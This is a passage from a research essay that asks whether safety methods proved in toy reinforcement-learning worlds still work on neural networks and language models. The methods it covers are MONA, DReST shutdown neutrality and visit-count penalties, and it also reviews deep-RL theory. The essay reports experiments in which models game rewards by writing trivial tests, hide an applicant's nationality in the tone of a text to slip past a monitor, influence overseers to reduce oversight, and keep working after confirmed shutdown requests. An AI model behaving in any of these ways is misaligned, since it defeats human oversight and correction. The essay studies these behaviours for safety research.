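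Suppose a model writes tests and then a program. Easy and thorough tests would both score 1 for correctness, but the program would pass all of the easy tests and only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the easy tests with 1 + 1 = 2 and the thorough tests with 1.6, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA credits both with 1, which removes the incentive to write easy tests. An overseer can then get thorough tests by giving them slightly more approval.

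Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them until the episode ends. The proof is a short argument from a causal diagram and does not require a tabular setting. But it covers only the objective, and a model might still pursue a multi-step hack because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training. MONA also does nothing to prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering the user.

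The toy test is a gridworld with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each block it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The episode ends when the camera detects a block falling in. The designers want one block in the hole, but an agent that first uses a block to obstruct the camera can push in both. If the intended plan takes 10 steps and this hack takes 30, the plan earns 0.9 points and the hack earns 1.7.

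Farquhar and colleagues computed policies with value iteration, which repeats the idealised update from the proof that Q-learning converges. Each repetition extends the agent's horizon by one step, so they could set the horizon exactly. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one block and stopped, but with a longer horizon it learned to obstruct the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task. Even with heavy noise, some horizons were long enough to solve the task but too short for the agent to learn to obstruct the camera.

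The researchers ran the programming example on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. One reward scored the model's tests for validity and correctness but ignored how much they covered, and the other counted how many the program passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote trivial tests and earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward from the same supervision, but its programs did better on the good tests. Both results held over ten training runs. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a "bad programmer", and they suspect that this affected how it explored.

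In their other language-model experiment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approves or rejects the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. The model had encoded nationality in its tone, describing the same income and expenses favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

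In one variation, to test the rule that approval must not depend on outcomes, the researchers let a frozen copy of a model finish the task and used the result as the approval for the first step. The hidden code came back because the model learned to influence the frozen copy through its tone. This is a good use of a toy theorem, because engineers could tell from its assumptions which part of the method they must not change, and the experiment confirmed it.

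Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems. An agent trained this way will not learn plans that people can't follow, whether harmful or brilliant. Their example of a brilliant one is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be excellent. While the harm from reward hacking remains limited, they would rather monitor for it and fix the reward. They make an exception for safety properties so important that even rare, disguised failures are intolerable. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because it selects for the failures that the monitor misses.

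Google DeepMind released the code for the gridworld, so anyone can repeat that experiment. It published transcripts for the language-model experiments, but Gemini's weights are private, so an outside group would have to rebuild those experiments on another model. All the results described here come from the team that proposed the method.

### Agents that don't mind how long they run

Elliott Thornley's approach to the off-switch problem is to train agents that have no preference about when they are shut down. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent should prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. Under their behavioural definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

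A reward maximiser normally finds the best option and repeats it, so random choice needs a special reward. Theirs is called DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent runs through the same gridworld many times, and in run number $i$ a coin worth $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,a - (i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

where $a$ is the number of earlier runs that had the same length as this one, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, and $\lambda$ is a number below 1, such as 0.9.

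In one gridworld, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown after two steps. If it presses a button, it gets an extra step and can reach a coin worth 4. Dividing by $m$ makes the two plans equal, since 2/2 and 4/4 are both 1. The other factor penalizes repetition. The first run gives a reward of 1 either way. In the second run, choosing the same length again gives $0.9^{0.5} \approx 0.95$, and switching gives $0.9^{-0.5} \approx 1.05$. The agent would do best by alternating, but it cannot remember or observe what it did in earlier runs, so its best option is to choose each length with probability 1/2. This gives an average total reward of 2.001 over two runs, compared with 1.949 for always choosing the same length.

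Thornley and colleagues measure success in two ways:

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_l \Pr(l)\log_2 \Pr(l) \qquad \text{Usefulness} = \sum_l \Pr(l)\,\frac{E[C \mid l]}{\max E[C \mid l]}$$

Here $\Pr(l)$ is the probability that the agent's run has length $l$, and $C$ is the value of the coins it collects. With two lengths, Neutrality is 1 for an agent that chooses each length half the time and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length. A split of 21% to 79% gives about 0.74. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length of its run. An agent that presses the button and takes the coin worth 2 has a Usefulness of 0.5.

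Any policy that maximises the DReST reward over two or more runs also has the highest possible Usefulness and Neutrality. This result only covers optimal policies, so Thornley and colleagues also trained tabular agents in nine small gridworlds, for 131,072 runs each. The agents learned to be useful and neutral, and didn't need many more runs than ordinary agents to become good at collecting coins.

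DReST does not work with Q-learning, because standard value-based methods settle on the highest-valued action and so can't learn to choose at random. It suits methods such as A2C, which adjust action probabilities directly, so it applies to learners that the theorem about safe interruptibility does not cover.

### From coins to language models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether DReST works on neural networks in worlds they have not seen. DReST repeats each world many times, which leaves less training time for different worlds, so the network might overfit. A2C and the related method PPO also use a second network to estimate future reward, and its estimates might swing back and forth because DReST gives the same action different rewards in different runs.

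They trained on 976 gridworlds for 100 million steps and tested on 200 others. None of the test worlds was a rotation, reflection or shifted copy of a training world. These are the averages over five training runs:

| Method and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

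The gain in Usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. Ordinary agents did better than DReST agents in the training worlds but worse in new ones. The researchers suggest that acting at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice descriptions of such gridworlds. On 1,000 new prompts, it always chose the best option for the length it had picked, and its Neutrality was 0.97. In another test, the model could earn a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. The ordinary version did so in 91% of cases and the DReST version in 47%.

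But 47% is close to chance, and DReST trains models to choose at random. An agent that resists shutdown half the time is not safe. Thornley and colleagues had anticipated this worry. Choosing at random is the right behaviour when each option leads to a definite length, but real-world actions usually change only the *probability* of an early shutdown. They argue that an agent with no preference between lengths, if it also meets some other plausible conditions, will never sacrifice anything to change those probabilities. It will behave roughly as you might if you were certain you couldn't affect your chance of dying at any moment.

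A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests this prediction. In one prompt, a model is drafting a speech for a mayor:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Pay to change the odds | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximises its expected score will pay. A neutral model won't, because paying costs it a point whenever shutdown comes.

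The researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, only on choices with definite lengths, and then gave them 500 prompts like this one. The average probability of paying to influence shutdown fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. If the models had just learned to choose at random, both figures would have moved towards 50%. Paying was the most likely answer on 59% of prompts for Qwen and 53% for Llama before training, and on fewer than 1% for either model afterwards.

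This result is impressive because it confirms the theory's prediction about a kind of choice that was absent from training. It is also incomplete, because the theory predicts that a neutral agent never pays, and the trained Qwen still pays in about three out of ten sampled answers. The test also used multiple-choice questions about shutdown, which are much easier to get right than a long task in which resistance could take many forms.

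### Thorstad's objection about cost

Thorstad argues that DReST reduces performance too much. He compares a neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because they will be richer that way whether or not they go to jail. That person mistakenly ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best with whatever time it has but ignores that it could get more time.

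In Thorstad's gridworld example, the agent has two steps and can gain three more by pressing a button. A DReST agent presses it half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. If the short run yields 2 coins and the long run 1,000, an ordinary agent collects 1,000 and the DReST agent averages 501. Thorstad says the loss can be arbitrarily large, which is true of the number of coins. As a share of the ordinary agent's total, the loss stays below half with two equally likely run lengths, but it could approach nine-tenths with ten.

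The high Usefulness scores don't answer this objection, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge, because the measure compares an agent only with others that run for the same time. They explain that scoring agents on total coins would reward a preference for longer runs, which they want to avoid. They respond to the objection by arguing that most real choices are between probabilities, and that a neutral agent then maximises its expected score as if the odds of shutdown were fixed, rather than choosing at random. They had not yet tested how well such agents perform overall.

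This answer removes the strangest drawback, but some of Thorstad's objection remains. In the mayor's example, neutrality loses half a point out of 6.5. The loss could be far larger if a minute spent requesting extra computing time would save a week's work, since a neutral agent won't give up even that minute. In many jobs, people could solve this by setting the running time themselves, but that wouldn't work for an agent that has to manage its own resources for months.

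The value of such training also depends on how often agents resist shutdown without it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, inserted shutdown requests into recorded tasks and tested seven current models 63,000 times. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recorded conversations with software developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Some models confirmed the signature but kept working, citing unfinished work as the reason.

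Non-compliance was usually much higher in runs without the signature check. On the command-line tasks it was 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5, which always complied when it could check the signature. This supports Thorstad's view that researchers should find out why agents resist before accepting the drawbacks of a remedy. A signature check is an easy way to resolve doubt about who sent a request, and it does not reduce performance. DReST does not address that doubt. It is better suited to models that put unfinished work above a confirmed request. Such models are rare so far, but Thornley and his co-authors designed DReST for more capable agents than those tested.

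### Penalising where a policy goes

The fourth method comes from *Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, which defined reward hacking by comparison with a base policy. The method keeps the trained policy close to that base policy, and a theorem determines how to measure closeness.

Express both rewards in standard deviations above their average under the base policy, and call them $\tilde z$ for the proxy and $z$ for the true reward. If their correlation is $\rho$, we can write

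$$\tilde z = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;e$$

where $e$ is the part of the proxy that is unrelated to the true reward. Training can raise the proxy by raising $z$, as the designer hopes, or by seeking out situations where $e$ happens to be high, which is reward hacking. How far it can raise the average of $e$ depends on how much the policy changes the situations it gets into. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the policy's visit counts, scaled so that they add up to 1, and compare them with those of the base policy $\pi_0$:

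$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\left(d^{\pi}(s,a) - d^{\pi_0}(s,a)\right)^2}{d^{\pi_0}(s,a)}$$

The average of $e$ can rise by at most the square root of this number. Rearranging gives the bound:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward might fall.

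Engineers more often penalise differences in action probabilities, but this may miss the danger when a single action changes everything that follows. For example, on the first step of a car's 100-step journey, the base policy takes a particular exit 1% of the time, and the exit leads to a different road for the rest of the journey. The trained policy always takes the exit but otherwise drives exactly like the base policy. The policies differ at only one step, so the $\chi^2$ difference between their action probabilities, averaged over the journey, is only 0.99. The $\chi^2$ difference between their visit counts is 99, because the car now spends nearly all its time on a road it used to visit rarely, where the proxy may be badly wrong.

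If the reward depends only on the state, the same bound holds for visits to states alone. The policy can then change its actions freely as long as it visits the same states about as often.

This penalty is harder to compute than one on actions. An engineer can read action probabilities directly from a network, but must estimate visit counts for a large world. Laidlaw and colleagues train another network to distinguish states visited by the new policy from those visited by the base policy, and use its output to estimate how much the two policies' visits differ.

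They tried the method in a gridworld about watering tomatoes and in four more realistic settings: driving in simulated traffic, setting restrictions in a simulated pandemic, dosing insulin for simulated patients, and fine-tuning a language model on human preferences. The $\chi^2$ penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty on action probabilities in all four realistic settings.

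The language-model result needs a different explanation from the others. When a model answers a single prompt, the user chooses the state, so training can't change which states the model visits, and comparing visit counts amounts to comparing the probabilities of answers. The remaining difference is that the penalty uses $\chi^2$ instead of KL divergence, the usual measure. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a thousand to certainty, the KL divergence is 6.9 and $\chi^2$ is 999. The new penalty is therefore much larger for big jumps towards rare answers, which a reward model has had the least chance to learn to score correctly.

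Of the four methods, this one kept the most of its theoretical guarantee in the move to neural networks. The bound doesn't depend on a learning rule or a table, so it still holds. But $\rho$ is as hard to know as the angle in the stopping rule for Goodhart's law, so engineers must choose the strength of the penalty by trial and error. When they do, the bound no longer guarantees the result.

### Counting the failures

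| Method | Toy result | Larger test | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Avoided side effects in five gridworlds | SafeLife, with neural networks and one random auxiliary reward | The method. The problem it was meant for changed. |
| MONA | Left the camera alone when looking one step ahead | Gemini 1.5 Flash, on writing code and judging loans | The method, and a theorem about incentives that doesn't guarantee behaviour |
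| DReST | Tabular agents became useful and neutral | PPO and A2C in 200 new gridworlds; language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters | The method, and part of a prediction about shutdown |
| Visit-count penalty | Tested on watering tomatoes | Traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators; a language model | The theorem and the method. With single prompts, only the choice of $\chi^2$ matters. |

We can't estimate from the table's four successes how likely the next toy method is to work on a larger system, because researchers rarely write papers about gridworld methods that failed on one. If one method in five worked on larger systems and only those were published, these four would represent twenty attempts. The four successes do refute the claim that methods from toy worlds never carry over, since one success is enough to disprove it.

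The effect sizes are also open to doubt. In every case, the method's inventors, or a team that included some of them, chose the environments and ran the larger test. According to its contribution statement, the MONA project also worked on a "promising environment" that didn't make it into the paper. There may have been an innocent reason, but readers can't tell how MONA did there. For MONA and the visit-count penalty, the toy and larger tests appeared in the same paper, so the gridworld may have illustrated a method the researchers already knew worked.

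Even a full count of failures wouldn't show that the theorems helped. In 2023 Turner was studying a neural network that steered a mouse through mazes towards cheese. He found that subtracting a pattern from the network's internal activity made the mouse ignore the cheese. His team then used the same method to change the tone of text from GPT-2-XL, a language model. The method, known as a steering vector, became a popular research tool. (He and a colleague later reported that it failed to raise Gemini's benchmark scores, so some negative results do become public.) It went from a toy maze to a language model without a proof at any stage. To find out what proofs add, one would have to compare how often toy methods with and without theorems still work outside toy settings.

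## How well reinforcement learning theory has predicted deep reinforcement learning

Safety research has too few cases to show how often a method still works in settings where its proof no longer applies. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a longer record, because researchers have adapted many tabular algorithms to neural networks and could measure how well each one played games.

### Three methods that outlived their proofs

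Q-learning tends to overestimate values because its update uses the highest estimated action value. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but the learner's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger estimate is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. Q-learning then passes this error back to the entries for earlier states.

In 2010 Hado van Hasselt proposed Double Q-learning, which keeps two tables and trains them on separate experience. One table picks the best next action and the other supplies its value:

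$$Q^A(s,a) \leftarrow Q^A(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^B(s',a^*) - Q^A(s,a)\right], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_b Q^A(s',b)$$

In the example, an action that by luck looks good in the first table still averages 0 in the second. Van Hasselt proved that double Q-learning, like Q-learning, converges to the optimal values.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) adapted double Q-learning to DQN, the network that had learned to play Atari games. DQN already kept an older copy of itself, called a target network, to calculate the values it learns from. In Double DQN, the current network picks the next action and the older copy estimates that action's value. The original argument for double Q-learning relied on a table of values and two independent estimators. Double DQN replaces the table with a network, and its estimators aren't independent because a network and its recent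 copy share many errors. It still reduced DQN's overestimation of action values and found better policies.

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, returned to the original double Q-learning design of training two value functions. Their agent beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and overestimated values less. This result, ten years after engineers adopted Double DQN, showed that the tabular analysis had identified a real defect in it. But to keep training stable, they had to reuse old experience and update the target networks less often, and they could not have derived either change from tabular theorems.

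The second case leads to PPO, the method behind much of today's language-model training. In 2002 Sham Kakade and John Langford proposed conservative policy iteration, which improves a policy by mixing in a little of a better one. An identity explains why the steps should be small. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new one $\pi'$,

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi'}(s,a)\, A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than what $\pi$ does on average in that state. The visit counts $d^{\pi'}$ belong to the new policy, which the learner has not tried yet. If the two policies are close, it can use the states that the old policy visited and bound the error. Every sufficiently small step in the right direction is then a guaranteed improvement.

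In 2015 John Schulman and colleagues extended this bound to neural networks in a method called TRPO. Their version subtracts a penalty from the expected improvement, equal to the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, multiplied by

$$\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the largest advantage. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, this number is about 40,000, so only minute steps would come with a guarantee. TRPO instead limits the *average* divergence over the states visited, to a size that engineers choose by hand. PPO, which followed in 2017, drops the limit and just removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio. The guarantee of improvement disappeared in these substitutions, but the advice to take small steps survived.

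Another assumption, "policy completeness", had failed even earlier. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* explains that the analysis of conservative policy iteration requires it. Policy completeness means that for every policy the learner can represent, it can also represent the policy that takes the best action in each state according to the first policy's action values. A table always meets this condition because it can represent any policy, but a network might not. The essay's author and two colleagues proved that without this condition, conservative policy iteration can fail even when the learner can represent the optimal policy.

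Exploration bonuses were harder to transfer to deep reinforcement learning. A tabular learner can count its visits to each state-action pair and add a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ to the reward for a pair it has visited $n$ times. The error in an average of $n$ measurements also shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with a large enough $\beta$ the learner almost never underrates an action. It keeps trying each action until it has enough evidence to reject that action, which lets theorists bound how long learning takes.

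In a video game, the exact same screen may never appear twice, so a count is useless. Tessler, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, complains that theorists mostly analyse count-based methods although "in DRL we can't count". Marc Bellemare and colleagues found a substitute in 2016, the pseudo-count. They train a model that gives each screen a probability, then compare the probability $\rho$ just before the model learns from a screen with the probability $\rho'$ just after:

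$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

If the model simply recorded frequencies, the pseudo-count would equal the true count. When the probability the model assigns to a screen rises from 0.02 to 0.03 after it sees that screen once more, the pseudo-count is about 1.9. With a neural network or similar model, the pseudo-count depends on which screens the model treats as alike, so it no longer measures statistical error, and the bound on learning time no longer holds. The bonus still helped agents explore *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game on which DQN had failed. But most deep agents still explore at random, which the theory of bonuses barely covers.

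### Divergence in theory and in practice

Other tabular results gave engineers a reason not to try deep Q-learning. In 1995 Leemon Baird published a small example in which every reward is zero and the learner can represent the correct values, yet its estimates grow without limit. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy gave a simpler example in 1997 with only two states. The first state leads to the second, which leads back to itself. There are no rewards, so both states are worth 0. The learner has a single parameter $w$ and estimates the first state's value as $w$ and the second's as $2w$.

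Suppose $w$ is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. An update to the first state compares its value of 1 with a target of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it raises $w$ to 1.08. This also raises the second state's value and therefore the next target. After a hundred such updates, $w$ is about 2,200. An update to the second state multiplies $w$ by only 0.96, so $w$ still grows if the learner updates both states equally often. An agent that updated each state in proportion to how often it visited it would update the second state far more, and $w$ would shrink to 0. This growth could not occur if each state's value had its own entry in a table.

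Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination of function approximation, off-policy learning, and bootstrapping (updating one estimate from another) the "deadly triad". According to *Learning to Play* (2026), most research for some time used linear function approximators, which have better convergence guarantees. DQN then combined all three ingredients and learned to play dozens of games, although anyone who treated the counterexamples to convergence as a forecast would have expected it to fail.

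Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, measured how often the danger appears. They trained 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each, which makes more than 57,000 runs. Since they limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, no true value could exceed 100. They called any estimate beyond that "soft divergence". The estimates never grew without bound in any run, but soft divergence was common:

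| Learning rule | Change made | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | All settings together | 61% |
| Q-learning | Bootstraps after 1 step | 94% |
| Q-learning | Bootstraps after 10 steps | 21% |
| Q-learning | Small network | 53% |
| Q-learning | Larger network | 67% |
| Double Q-learning | All network sizes | About 10% |

The value estimates often rose above a million and then came back down. The same happens in the toy example if the learner has a second adjustable parameter. Agents with unrealistic value estimates also tended to play worse.

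Before the experiment, van Hasselt and colleagues wrote down six hypotheses, several drawn from the simple theory. Five held up, including that less bootstrapping and less off-policy data would make learning more stable. The sixth, that larger networks would be more stable because they would behave more like tables, failed. That failure matters for anyone who hopes that tabular theorems will become more accurate as networks grow. So the theory was good for identifying the causes of instability but poor for estimating its severity.

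Theory could also suggest ways to fix deep reinforcement learning algorithms. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) used a linear approximation to study when a network's update still brings value estimates closer together, as the tabular update does. They used this analysis to build an algorithm for simulated robots that stayed stable without target networks or a second value function. It performed about as well as or better than the best methods on standard tests.

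### The effective horizon

Most of these comparisons check whether a theory correctly predicts the direction of an effect. Cassidy Laidlaw asked whether any theory could predict how long a deep agent takes to learn a given task. But many bounds depend on quantities, such as the number of states, that nobody knew for most popular benchmarks.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, wrote a program that lists every state an environment can reach. Their collection, BRIDGE, contains exact tables for 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen, a set of generated games, and 33 gridworlds. The largest have tens of millions of states. They shortened some environments to between 10 and 200 steps to keep the tables manageable. They ran PPO and DQN on each environment for five million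 steps. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

The tables showed that in 104 of the 155 environments, an agent acts optimally if it always chooses the action with the highest value under a completely random policy. PPO solved 80 of those 104 environments, but only 15 of the other 51.

An agent that picks the action with the highest average reward under random play can miss the best reward. For example, going left might lead to a choice between rewards of 10 and 0, while going right leads to a reward of 6 whatever the agent does next. Under random play, left is worth 5 and right is worth 6, so the agent goes right and misses the 10. If it considers every sequence of two actions, it finds the 10.

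Laidlaw and colleagues built an algorithm, GORP, that generalises this. At each step it tries every sequence of $k$ actions, finishes the episode at random $m$ times after each one, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return. With $A$ actions to choose from, this takes $A^k m$ episodes per step. The effective horizon expresses that cost as a single exponent:

$$H = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

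Here $m_k$ is the smallest number of random endings that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. If there are three actions and GORP looks two steps ahead and needs 81 random endings, the exponent $H$ is $2 + \log_3 81 = 6$. For an episode of $T$ steps, GORP needs $T^2A^H$ steps of experience, whereas the worst-case bound grows like $TA^T$.

If only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, random endings almost never complete it, and $H$ is about as large as $T$. If every correct action earns a reward, $H$ is small. It stays small even if the agent receives all those rewards at the end, because the agent can still tell from random endings which first action was better.

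For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, with three actions, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ training steps. The bound based on the effective horizon, which is at most 10.2, is about 180 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so even the tighter bound was at least a hundred times too high.

Across BRIDGE, the bounds compared with PPO's results as follows:

| Predictor | Rank correlation with PPO's learning time | Typical factor by which it was off | Accuracy in predicting whether PPO would succeed |
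|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Time for random play to try everything | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Exploration with bonuses | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Planning window that ignores later rewards | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| DQN's actual learning time | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

Always guessing that PPO would succeed would have been right 61% of the time, so the worst-case bound added almost no predictive value. Ranking environments by effective horizon matched their difficulty for PPO slightly better than ranking them by another deep agent's performance.

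The effective horizon was less convincing on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of their gridworlds and compared predicted and actual changes in learning time. For PPO, the correlation was 0.48 using the effective horizon and 0.20 using the older planning window. For DQN, the planning window did better, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.35.

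These predictions are retrospective in two respects. Laidlaw and colleagues noticed the pattern about random play in BRIDGE, then tested the measure they derived from it on the same environments. Calculating the effective horizon also requires a complete table, from which one could calculate the best policy directly. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the measure leaves out generalisation from one state to similar ones.

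### The sequel and later tests

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) addressed part of that gap in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They modified each BRIDGE environment so that every step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. An agent can no longer memorise a sequence of moves, so it must learn how to act in states it has not seen. Their new algorithm, SQIRL, explores at random, trains a network to predict returns, and then looks only a few steps ahead.

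The proof for SQIRL assumes much less about the network than earlier theory did. The network has to predict well on new examples of the kind it trained on, and errors must not grow too much when it uses one prediction to train the next. SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 environments, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It solved 85% of those that both PPO and DQN solved and none of those that both failed to solve. Its learning times had a correlation of 0.83 with PPO's, compared with only 0.48 between PPO's and DQN's. These results are good evidence that the same environments are easy for SQIRL and PPO, but weaker evidence that the two succeed for the same reason. Another limitation is that SQIRL's two main settings were tuned separately for each environment.

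Two papers from 2025 extended the idea beyond BRIDGE. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* studies a mismatch that arises, roughly, when a model chooses each action as if its later actions would come from its original policy. In 140 random MDPs with at most 122 states each, this mismatch was larger where the estimated effective horizon was longer. Because the MDPs were so small, the result supports the mathematics more than any claim about deep learning.

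The other paper, *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), applies the finding about random play to language models. It proves that picking the token with the highest value under the random policy is always optimal when a model writes a solution one token at a time and receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The proof takes only a few lines. A token's value under the random policy is the probability of reaching a correct answer if every later token is chosen at random. If that probability is above zero, a correct answer is still reachable. An agent that always picks the highest-valued token therefore keeps a correct answer reachable at every step, if one exists.

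The values in the theorem can't be measured in practice. If only one particular ten-token ending is correct, choosing tokens at random finds it about once in 10⁵¹ attempts. ROVER, the practical method from He et al., keeps the uniform average over tokens in its update but samples its answers from the pretrained model, so it does not learn those values. With an 8-billion-parameter model, ROVER still beat the strongest competing method by 8.2 percentage points on three sets of competition problems. As with Double DQN, the proof doesn't cover the method that was tested, so ROVER's success can't confirm the theorem's explanation.

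### Do convergence theorems explain PPO?

Some AI safety researchers think the convergence theorems are still a good guide to what algorithms like PPO do. In an online debate, one side argued that the theorems must hold to a reasonable degree, or nobody would use reinforcement learning, and that engineers who put a reward in a certain place usually get an agent that goes there. On this view, PPO approximates an idealised algorithm that provably finds the best policy, and it is fair to call the trained agent a reward maximiser.

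The other side asked for one interesting task on which a convergence theorem applies to PPO, and was given none. It mainly objected that the theorem faces two obstacles a better proof would not remove, which goes further than Ngo's point that the proofs cover only tabular learners. The theorem requires the agent to visit every state infinitely often, and a robot that tried would soon destroy itself. A capable agent might also set its own learning rate to zero, ending the process the theorem describes. This side also made Turner's distinction between reaching a reward in training and pursuing it elsewhere.

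The critics have the stronger argument. PPO's success is evidence for PPO, which would have worked equally well if nobody had proved anything about tabular learners. A theorem about unlimited training implies that the learner eventually succeeds in every BRIDGE environment, so it can't explain why PPO solved 95 of them within five million steps and failed on 60. The effective horizon explains much of that difference because it concerns limited experience in a particular environment. The defenders are right that theory can explain deep reinforcement learning, but the effective horizon is a different kind of theory from theorems about unlimited training.

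### Why the record may flatter safety theorems

Double Q-learning, conservative policy iteration and exploration bonuses all led to useful deep methods, but all three lost their guarantees when adapted to neural networks. If safety theorems fare similarly, engineers can expect some of them to lead to good training methods, but almost none to provide guarantees that hold for neural networks. Even fewer may lead to good training methods than these examples suggest, because the examples leave out theoretical results that never produced a useful deep method.

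Atari scores showed whether Double DQN helped, so nobody had to trust the proof behind it. Engineers could keep the ideas that raised the score and drop the rest. Safety guarantees call for further caution because people most want them where they have no such score, such as for an agent more capable than any they have tested, or one that might behave well only while they are watching. A safety method whose proof no longer applied, and which had also stopped working, could therefore stay in use for a long time.

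Benchmarks can mislead researchers even when scores are plentiful. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) shows that the Atari algorithms that do best after 200 million frames are often not the best after 100,000 interactions. For years, researchers working with little data assumed the same algorithms would do best in both settings and left a simple 2016 design called "dueling" out of their comparisons. A later method built on dueling had reported an 82% gain. In Korkmaz's direct comparison, plain dueling scored 15% higher than one implementation of that method and 11% lower than another. Safety researchers face the same problem when they test a method on small models and short training runs, but they may not have a second set of scores to check their results against.

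This objection is weaker for safety failures that are easy to observe. When a model writes a bad program that passes its own tests, a separate set of tests can reveal the fault, so engineers can select methods that reduce reward hacking much as they selected methods for Atari. The objection is strongest for properties like interruptibility, where a low failure rate may not be good enough. Double Q-learning's estimates became unrealistic in about one run in ten, which is tolerable in a game because a researcher who notices the problem can restart the run.

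## What changes when learning starts from a large pretrained model

The networks in the Atari experiments started with no information about their games. A language model starts reinforcement learning after training on trillions of words, which makes some of the simple theory's idealisations less accurate and others more accurate.

A blank table is a poor model of a pretrained language model, because a language model can learn only from answers it produces. If it gives a certain kind of answer once in a million attempts, and a training run samples eight answers to each of 100,000 prompts, that kind of answer will appear 0.8 times on average. There is a 45% chance that it never appears, in which case its reward has no effect, however high.

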